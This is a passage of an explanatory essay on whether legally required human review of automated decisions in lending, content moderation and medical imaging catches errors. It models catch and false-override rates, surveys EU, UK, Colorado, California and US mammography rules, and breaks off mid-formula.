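# Required human review of automated decisions: real oversight or rubber stamp?

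## Human review jobs and how to measure what they do

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided, either before the decision takes effect or after someone affected by it has objected. Banks, hospitals, social media companies and public agencies employ people to do this. Reviewing may be a person's whole job or take only a few minutes of it, and the system may be a modern AI model or an old set of fixed rules. People in the field often call the reviewer "the human in the loop". The practice is based on the expectation that this person will notice the system's mistakes and correct them.

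A social media company uses a classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden. The classifier deletes a post as hate speech, and the woman who wrote it appeals, saying she was quoting an insult to condemn it. A moderator reads the post and the rule, then restores the post or leaves it down.

A bank loan officer reviews an application from a small bakery. A scoring model, which uses past loans to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, has put the bakery just below the cutoff, but the refusal letter has not gone out. The officer knows about a new supply contract that the model did not use and has to judge whether it is a reason to lend.

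Software has outlined a possible haemorrhage on a CT scan of a patient's head and attached a probability to it. A radiologist reads the images, writes her report and signs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case as a worked example, which also includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance.

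### Who requires the review, and when it happens

A statute can require human review. In the European Union, data protection law, the law on online platforms and the AI Act each contain some version of this requirement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a study of penalties and oversight, notes that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for uses on that list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

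Professional licences have a similar effect and often predate the technology. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives the examples of a physician signing a diagnosis and an engineer stamping structural plans. It separates these legal constraints from softer ones, where clients or the public expect a person to be involved. Accountancy in India has a legal constraint. AI can draft the figures, but only a chartered accountant can certify the statements, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). The accountant is still needed because someone has to be accountable for the certificate, whether or not software could do the work.

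Whether medical software needs a human reader depends largely on the terms of its regulatory approval. Fortune (2024) reported that European regulators in 2022 approved an Oxipit program that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays with no human reader. In the United States, radiology professionals had told the Food and Drug Administration in 2020 that approving such systems would be premature. An insurer or other payer can also require a reader by paying for a scan only when a physician has signed the report, and a company can adopt the rule voluntarily. Technology leaders regularly promise "humans in the loop" in response to public fears about lost jobs and machine errors, but *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) notes that it remains unsettled who these people are and where they fit in.

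The radiologist and the loan officer act before a decision affects the patient or the bakery. The moderator does complaint review, which means reviewing a decision already in force, and only because the affected user objected. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical moment because a person can still prevent the harm. EU platform law nonetheless puts the human at the complaint stage. Schwemer and Koivisto's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) points out that a platform may therefore automate everything that comes earlier, and that a later review may not undo the damage from a wrongful removal.

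Reviews also differ in how many cases they cover. A radiologist who must sign every report sees every scan. Other reviewers see only a selection, such as complaints, cases the machine scored as doubtful, high-stakes cases or a random sample. Selection saves labour, but it can have legal consequences. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the British regulator's draft guidance as treating ad hoc spot checks as insufficient. Selection also means that nobody sees some errors. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) proposes sending scarce human effort to selected parts of each case, and notes that the remaining parts then get only the machine's assessment. Machine errors tend to repeat from case to case, so many can go unnoticed this way. The paper recommends also giving a random fraction of cases a full human review.

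### What the reviewer is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine reasons a regulator might want a person in an automated process, including correcting errors, preserving jobs and moving liability from one party to another. It calls the job-preserving role the "warm body" role, because a person can fill it just by being present. For the liability role, it borrows the term "liability sponge", meaning someone who takes the legal and moral blame for a bad outcome, possibly without having had the power to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as responsibility without agency.

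One role can do all three. The radiologist may see that the outlined region is a scanner artefact and correct the software. The hospital keeps her position partly because somebody has to sign. Her signature also has legal weight. AJMC (2026), an American managed-care journal, notes that current US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that arguments about catching errors often hide professionals' interest in keeping their work. They don't think that protecting jobs is illegitimate, but they object that hiding this aim also hides the alternatives. A regulator who wants fewer errors could require a more accurate machine instead, and might get a better result with no reviewer at all. If the aim is to keep doctors or truck drivers in work, the public should be able to weigh that benefit against any extra injuries.

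Some of the remaining reasons on their list have little to do with accuracy. A person may be there to give the applicant an explanation, or because a decision made by a machine alone seems to disrespect the applicant's dignity. Counting errors is a poor test of a review that exists for those reasons, but legislators and companies usually justify human review as a safeguard against mistakes, and for that purpose it is the right test.

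### The error rate after review

Suppose that a machine gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the machine's right outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. (An override is any decision to replace the machine's output with a different one.) After the review, two groups of errors remain: the machine's mistakes that the reviewer let through, and the new ones that the reviewer made. The error rate is then

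e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review it would have been *e*. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for the review to reduce errors at all:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Reviewers also spoil good decisions. This second term is easy to forget because most discussion of oversight concerns the errors reviewers miss. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, includes among the risks to control the possibility that reviewers may introduce new errors.

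The more accurate the machine is, the lower a reviewer's false override rate must be for review to reduce errors. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, times the false override rate. Of 10,000 decisions, 300 would be wrong and 9,700 right. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones removes 120 errors. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the right ones, that adds 97 errors, and the total falls from 300 to 277. At a false override rate of 2%, the reviewer adds 194 errors and the total rises to 374. Above about 3.1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed.

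The required ratio is 9 for a machine that errs 10% of the time and 99 for one that errs 1% of the time. So a reviewer whose skill stays the same can be useful when a bank or hospital first installs a system and harmful once the system has improved.

The same arithmetic shows why reviewing a selection of decisions can be better than reviewing all of them. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions, this person would correct 120 errors and create 485. If the machine instead flagged 500 doubtful cases, 100 of them wrong, the reviewer would correct 40 errors and create 20, a modest gain, though 200 of the machine's 300 errors would go unreviewed. The calculation is generous in assuming that the reviewer does as well on doubtful cases as on ordinary ones.

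Catching more errors therefore does not guarantee a better result. An experiment with AI reviewers illustrates this, though it is not evidence about people. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one language model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected answers. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. The experiment also shows why the catch rate has to count corrected errors rather than flagged ones, since a rejection helps only if a right answer replaces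 the wrong one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical makes them readier to object, which will probably raise both *c* and *f*. Better information or more expertise can raise *c* without raising *f*.

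All of this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is much harder in some of the three workplaces than in others. A cancer that the reader missed often becomes apparent later. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Careful people may still disagree about whether a post broke a rule on hate speech.

Published figures are seldom enough to calculate *c* and *f*. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount the well-known American case of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without any human involvement were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination. The reviewers may account for a good part of the gap between the two figures,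 but the audit compared two different groups of cases. It also counted only accusations that went ahead, so it cannot show how many genuine frauds the reviewers let go.

### Why approval figures are not enough

A rubber stamp is a review that approves nearly everything, right or wrong, and so corrects almost no errors. In the formula, *c* and *f* are both close to zero, so the error rate stays about the same as it was before review. Such a review does little direct damage, but it takes time and money and can mislead people. The EDPS warns that both the organisations that use a system and the people subject to it may assume that human operators will catch whatever goes wrong.

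The approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers leave unchanged, is not enough by itself to identify a rubber stamp, because it equals 1 − ec − (1 − e)f and so depends on three unknowns. The invented cases below all have an approval rate of 99%.

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Approval rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
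| 10% | 10% | 0% | 99% | 9% |
| 3% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 3.9% |

The first reviewer is perfect and checks a good machine. The second is close to a rubber stamp. The third overrides one case in a hundred at random, which makes the results worse. An outsider who saw only the approval rate could not tell them apart. This is presumably why the ICO's early guidance, as summarised in Data Protection Report (2019), was concerned with reviewers who routinely agree and cannot demonstrate that they have assessed the output, rather than with routine agreement alone.

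A high override rate is just as ambiguous. It may come from an attentive reviewer, a meddlesome one or a bad system, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats frequent intervention as a sign that the system was not fit for use in the first place. The checklist therefore lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as separate measures. To measure error detection, an organisation has to know the right answer in some cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. It can re-examine a sample of agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, or add seeded errors to the queue, which are cases with a known wrong output.

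Platforms and regulators publish reversal rates for complaint reviews, meaning the share of decided complaints in which the original decision changed. These rates cover only contested decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. Their cases are missing from both the reversals and the total. A reversal rate of 30% is therefore compatible with a catch rate, over all of the machine's wrong decisions, of 30% or of well under 1%.

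### When some errors are worse than others

The formula so far gives every error the same weight. If correcting a wrong output does *w* times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, the condition becomes w × e × c > (1 − e) × f. At an error rate of 3%, the catch rate must be more than about 3.2 times the false override rate if *w* is 10, and more than about 323 times if *w* is one tenth. The people involved may also disagree about *w*, because a wrongful refusal costs the bank some interest but may put the baker out of business.

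In medical imaging, a single weight is too crude because the machine can either miss a disease that is present (a false negative) or report one that is absent (a false positive). Most diseases that radiologists look for are uncommon, so even a fairly accurate program can produce far more false positives than false negatives, and its total error count then mostly reflects the false positives.

Suppose that 10,000 scans include 60 cancers, and that the software misses 10 of them and raises 290 false alarms, an error rate of 3%. A radiologist then dismisses 100 of the false alarms, but also dismisses 5 of the 50 cancers that the software found. Errors fall from 300 to 205. The catch rate is 33% and the false override rate is about 0.05%, a ratio far above the simple formula's threshold of 32. The review spares 100 healthy patients further tests, but it raises the number of missed cancers from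 10 to 15. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 20 false alarms should conclude that this review did harm.

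## What the law counts as a genuine human review

Legislators usually define a genuine review by whether the reviewer could change the decision, looked at the evidence and understood the system's output. They have rarely defined it by its results, so a bank can meet most of these tests without knowing what share of the system's errors its loan officers catch.

The legal test for a genuine human review matters to a bank for two reasons, and both can apply under the same law. Some laws exempt a decision from their rules on automation if a person genuinely reviewed it before it was made, so the bank wants to show that its loan officer really decided. Others give applicants the right to a human review after a refusal, and the bank must then provide one that meets the test.

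### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

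Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". A bank could not, for example, escape it by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow this. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as a reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

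In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit scoring in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores but makes no loans. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted, Article 22 would not cover the bureau, and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

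After this ruling, a lender can no longer assume that placing an employee between the score and the refusal letter counts as genuine human review. But the Court did not define "strongly". If a bank's officers follow the score in 99% of cases, they appear to rely on it strongly, but careful officers checking an accurate score would agree with it just as often. A court could learn more from records of what the officers read and of loans they made despite a low score.

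A second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned the explanation that people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but a company might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The Court linked this right to the right to contest the decision, since people cannot usefully dispute a score they do not understand. A loan officer who reviews a refusal needs much the same information,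 but may not have it if the score came from an outside bureau.

Britain has written the anti-evasion test into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as in credit scoring.

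The same reform also reduced the legal consequences of a finding of "no meaningful involvement". Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For other personal data, an organisation may now automate significant decisions as long as it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender can therefore refuse applicants automatically and involve a person only when someone objects.

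The Information Commissioner's Office has long told organisations that reviewers must be active. They should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the input data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Slaughter and May reads the draft guidance to mean that spot checks are insufficient. If that is right, a lender that examines one refusal in fifty cannot present the other forty-nine as human decisions, even if the sample helps it find faults in the model.

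### New rights to review in credit

Article 22 gives little help to an applicant whose lender used a score as one consideration among several. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers many of these cases. Since 20 November 2026, its Article 18(8) has applied whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data" and, unlike Article 22, it does not include the word "solely". The consumer can request and obtain human intervention, which the directive divides into three rights: to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing; to express a point of view; and to request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. The lender must tell consumers about these rights.

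The directive is much less precise about the reviewer. Article 18(8) does not mention the reviewer's training or authority, or the evidence the reviewer must consider. A lender could argue that an employee who corrects a typing error, runs the same model again and confirms the result has carried out a review. National laws that implement the directive may be stricter.

The right also belongs only to consumers, and the directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000. A bakery that borrows for its business cannot use Article 18(8). The GDPR may still help if the baker is a sole trader, because it protects individuals' data, but it does not protect an incorporated bakery itself.

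Colorado describes the reviewer in far more detail. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the Act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), includes financial and lending services among the decisions covered. The Act applies when an automated output "materially influences" such a decision. If the outcome is adverse, the person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), counts a refusal as adverse, along with terms so much worse than other people's that they effectively limit access.

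The bill's definition of meaningful human review has five parts. *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a summary of the enacted version by the law firm Lathrop GPM, lists the same five.

- The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A call-centre employee who can only read out the reasons for a refusal would not qualify.
- The reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence that is available. For a loan, this would presumably mean documents such as payslips or bank statements, as opposed to the score that a model derived from them.
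- The reviewer must have training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer must not "default to the system output". This is the part that comes closest to banning rubber stamps, and the hardest to verify from the outcome alone.
- The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The company need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

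The review matters more because the Act's right to correct data is narrow. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a wrong income figure corrected, but has to rely on the reviewer if the data are all accurate and the score does not reflect a new job.

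In Colorado, companies must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that the EU's credit directive does not have. Careful review is most expensive where companies refuse many applicants for small sums, so those applicants could be the first to lose the right to it. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules on when a company may decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

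### Colorado's presumption about scores

The rules that the department adopted on 19 November 2026 also cover the person who sees the score before making the initial decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this presumption, the company needs evidence. It can show that the decision-maker analysed substantial information other than the output and had the necessary time, authority and subject expertise. It can also point to a decision that went against the output.

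The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, though records of the interviews and work sample reviews would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on the ranked list without doing any other review cannot rebut the presumption.

The presumption very probably applies to lending too. The provision that Staney quotes refers to the "Deployer", the Act's general term for a business that uses such a system, and the Act covers lending decisions. In August, the first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined a financial or lending service to include extending credit. PYMNTS reports that the adopted definition expressly adds loan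 servicing and debt collection. This conclusion depends on how the definitions fit together, but it would be odd for a score to count when a recruiter sees it and not when a loan officer does.

A lender that rebuts the presumption falls outside the Act for that decision, and the applicant loses the right to a second review. The applicant is no worse off if the first officer really examined the file. But a lender with good paperwork and inattentive officers might rebut the presumption just as easily.

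Using contrary decisions as evidence could also have an unwanted effect. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes the August draft, in which the presumption arose only if the output agreed with the final outcome. Under the provisions Staney quotes, the company can instead offer disagreement as rebuttal evidence. A lender could strengthen that evidence by having officers override a few scores each month. If they chose the cases badly, they would add errors while appearing more independent.

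According to Staney, when someone requests a review after a refusal, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review. The ban should make the reviewer less likely to defer to a second machine opinion, although the reviewer may already know the first one.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the presumption and to delay the duties for at least twelve months after publishing the final rules. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objected that this would not bind future enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and Staney reports that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement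 until two weeks after the judge rules.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's and also cover lending. They apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement counts if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must generally let people opt out of automation or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. So in California, as under the GDPR, a qualifying review exempts a decision from the rules, whereas Colorado starts by presuming that the system influenced the decision.

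### Platforms and the AI Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must give users at least six months to complain about decisions such as the removal of a post. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

The wording of Article 20(6) allows several arrangements. A moderator may read every disputed post, or software may propose decisions while a smaller team supervises. "Supervision" does not obviously require a person to examine each complaint in full, and the article does not specify what qualifies staff or how much time they should have. Platforms must publish complaint and reversal figures, but Article 20(6) does not require them to check whether the staff were right.

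Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee their use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

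These provisions do not generally require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which matches faces or other bodily features at a distance. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not impose this duty on a bank that scores loan applicants.

Article 14 also takes effect on the postponed date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's high-risk list. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including much medical imaging software, it takes effect on 2 August 2028. Content moderation is not on the high-risk list, so the moderator's role still depends on the Digital Services Act.

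### How the duty arises in medical imaging

Colorado's test leaves out much of what hospitals and platforms do. The Colorado General Assembly's bill, as introduced, excluded content moderation and exempted both medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and most decisions by healthcare providers. In American medical imaging, the duty to have a human reader comes instead from several sets of rules, most of them written before modern AI.

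State licensing laws reserve the practice of medicine, including diagnosis, for licensed professionals, so a hospital cannot simply issue the software's finding as its own diagnosis. These laws determine who may take responsibility for a report, but not how a radiologist should check a region the software has outlined on a scan.

Mammography has more specific federal rules. An interpreting physician must be licensed, must have read at least 240 examinations under supervision to qualify, and must normally read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified. Each report must name the physician who interpreted the images. Unusually, the rules also require clinics to track outcomes. Clinics must follow up positive results, compare them with biopsy findings, and calculate figures such as the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for more tests, for the clinic and for each physician.

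That audit comes closer to measuring errors than anything in Colorado's definition, but it cannot produce a catch rate because it evaluates the physician's final reading without comparing it with the software's result. It is also less reliable for detecting missed cancers than false alarms. The clinic must review earlier mammograms when it learns that a patient later developed breast cancer, but it may never learn of some cases.

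The FDA authorises medical software for a stated use, which for many imaging products is to assist a clinician. Its rule for triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading queue, specifies that the product does not remove cases from the queue. A hospital that let such software dismiss scans unread would be using it for an unauthorised purpose. Products certified to work without a reader have a different stated use.

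The remaining requirement concerns payment. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays separately for producing an image and for a physician's interpretation of it, and it pays the physician's fee only if the interpretation is written. Removing one of these requirements would leave the others in place. For example, if the FDA approved mammography software that needed no human reader, the clinic would still have to name an interpreting physician in the report.

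### Whether better legal tests answer Green's objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most systematic criticism of such laws. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted legislation, eight were guidance and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. Some of the policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm, and the most demanding require human input to be "meaningful".

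Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that the great majority of it shows they cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions. Yet legislators seldom cite evidence that oversight works, and policy documents that discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

The second objection, which follows from the first, is that a requirement for human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, because people assume someone will catch its mistakes. An agency may then adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, and afterwards blame a junior official for failing to correct it. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification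 before the agency could proceed.

The first objection does not prove that review makes decisions worse, because a reviewer who misses most of the machine's errors can still reduce the total number of errors if they override few enough correct decisions. Whether the review is worthwhile also depends on its cost.

The second objection can hold even when the reviewer helps. Suppose that officials working alone get 15% of cases wrong and an agency replaces them with an algorithm that gets 30% wrong. A reviewer who brings that down to 20% corrects many errors, but the public is still worse off than before. If the agency bought the algorithm only because a human would be required to check it, the requirement contributed to the harm. A survey of policy documents shows that many legislators treat human oversight as a reason to permit an algorithm, but it cannot show how often this leaves the public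 worse off.

Defenders of the newer laws can reply that these laws require more than a human's presence. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by naming a human who decides in name only. Colorado requires primary evidence, and a company that wants to rebut the presumption must also prove that the decision-maker had enough time. The AI Act directly addresses automation bias. This reply is a good answer to the complaint that any human reviewer will satisfy the law, but a weaker answer to Green's evidence about reviewers' ability. The survey already included laws that demanded "meaningful" review, such as Washington State's rules on facial recognition, and a trained person with full authority may still miss most errors.

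The new conditions mostly govern what goes into a review. "The time reasonably necessary" sets no number of minutes, and training does not guarantee that the reviewer can recognise a bad score. None of the credit laws requires a lender to re-examine a sample of cases in which the officer agreed with the machine, or to plant errors in the queue as a test. The Colorado bill's examples of records to keep for three years are software version identifiers, change logs and documents on efforts to reduce risks; they do not include overrides or their accuracy. Its annual reporting duty covers the attorney general's enforcement actions and the chances given to companies to fix violations. The EDPS checklist includes an error detection rate, but it is guidance, not a statutory standard.

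The table compares the rules. Where it mentions guidelines, the statute itself is less specific.

| Rule | Who must review | When | Powers | Evidence of real review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Under the guidelines, someone with authority and competence | Before the decision, to avoid "solely automated" status; otherwise usually on request afterwards | Change the decision | Actual influence on the result and consideration of all relevant data (guidelines) |
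| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22C | A person whose involvement is "meaningful" | Before the decision, to avoid "solely automated" status; otherwise on request afterwards | Go against the recommendation (guidance) | Active assessment; the extent of profiling also matters |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, through human intervention; no stated qualifications | On request, when the assessment involves automated processing | Review the assessment and the credit decision | None specified |
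| Colorado SB 26-189, review after a refusal | A trained person whom the company designates | Within 45 days of a request, if commercially reasonable | Approve, modify or override | Primary evidence considered, no defaulting to the output, enough information about the system, no help from AI |
| Colorado rules, rebutting the presumption | The original decision-maker | Before or during the decision | Conduct an independent review and disagree with the output | Analysis of other substantial information, necessary time, expertise; contrary decisions can help |
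| California's automated decision rules | Someone who can interpret the output | Before the decision, to fall outside the rules; an appeal is one alternative to an opt-out | Make or change the decision | Analysis of the output and other relevant information |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | "Appropriately qualified staff", as supervisors | After a user complains | Reverse the platform's decision | Not solely automated; no standard for the individual check |
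| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training and authority | While the system is in use; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Disregard, override or stop the system | Ability to understand and oversee the system; no general duty to check each case |
| US mammography | A licensed physician who meets federal experience requirements | Before the final report | Make the final interpretation | Named physician, minimum reading volumes and an outcome audit, but no comparison with the software's output |

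## How much time a reviewer has and what careful checking costs

The time a reviewer can spend on a case is the staff hours available divided by the number of cases. If a company requires a person to check every decision and does not hire more people as volume grows, each check gets shorter. Eventually the reviewer has no time to open the documents and can only glance at the machine's output.

### One reviewer and 10,000 decisions

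Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 300 of them (3%) wrong. One reviewer has 140 hours a month for checking, which is enough to spend about 50 seconds on every decision or 12 minutes on each of 700 decisions. Suppose also that the reviewer corrects 10% of the wrong decisions they check when they spend 50 seconds on each and 80% when they spend 12 minutes, and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones in either case.

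| Cases reviewed | Time per case | Wrong decisions among them | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 seconds | 300 | 30 | 97 | 367 |
| 700 at random | 12 minutes | 21 | 17 | 7 | 290 |
| The 700 least certain, 15% of them wrong | 12 minutes | 105 | 84 | 6 | 222 |

When the reviewer checks every decision, the lender ends up with more errors than with no review at all. Checking a random sample gives the reviewer enough time per case, but most of that time is spent on decisions that were already right, and the reviewer reads about 42 files for each error corrected. If the reviewer is sent the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, the figure is about eight files per error corrected.

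The lender could also hire more people. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions would take 2,000 hours, which is the work of about 14 reviewers, and would leave 157 errors. The first reviewer, working on the least certain cases, would remove 78 errors in 140 hours. The others would remove a further 65 in 1,860 hours, or one error for every 29 hours of work. The extra reviewers may be worth paying for if a wrong refusal can close a business, but they are hard to justify if the applicant can just apply again.

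In the third row, 195 errors remain among the 9,300 decisions that nobody reads, so some of the 700 reviews should still go to random cases.

The most doubtful assumption is that the false override rate stays constant. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. When other radiologists read the same images as one list, without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy ones. The researchers think these readers gradually noticed how common cancer was on the list and became more willing to recall women. The readers also had no earlier images or patient histories, which may explain part of the difference.

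For the lender, selecting cases for review stops helping once the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 14% of the correct decisions in the selected pile. A pile with 15% errors is much less extreme than a list with 50% cancers, but the lender should still measure false overrides on the selected cases.

### Measured reading times

Less than a minute is enough for some tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 readers in England who examined the mammograms of nearly 1.07 million women. A reader took a median of 36 seconds per woman and a mean of 69. Two readers examined each woman's images independently, and screening found about 81% of the cancers that came to light within three years. These readers have all the images on the screen and have trained for years to make this one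 judgement. A loan officer comparing bank statements with an application form can do much less in 36 seconds.

*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reports that seven readers at one English centre each examined between 20,080 and 74,028 cases over four years. The busiest averaged about 18,500 cases a year, which would take only about 355 hours at a mean of 69 seconds each.

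Staff numbers can overstate the time available for checking. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If the lender's reviewer could spend only 36% of 140 working hours on reviews, the time per decision would fall from 50 seconds to 18.

Reported times also depend on what the researchers count. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured a mean of 21 seconds without AI, but they stopped timing at the decision and left out the write-up. They cite an earlier study that measured 63 seconds. A company that reports its minutes per review should say whether that time includes opening the file and recording reasons.

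Most moderation decisions on social media get no human time. According to Works in Progress, machines make 94% of them on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

### When checking pays the reviewer

A reviewer who has 12 minutes for a case may not use them. Careful checking takes effort, and approving a wrong decision often has no consequences for the person who approved it. For a reviewer who considers only their own costs, checking pays if

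e × d × L > k

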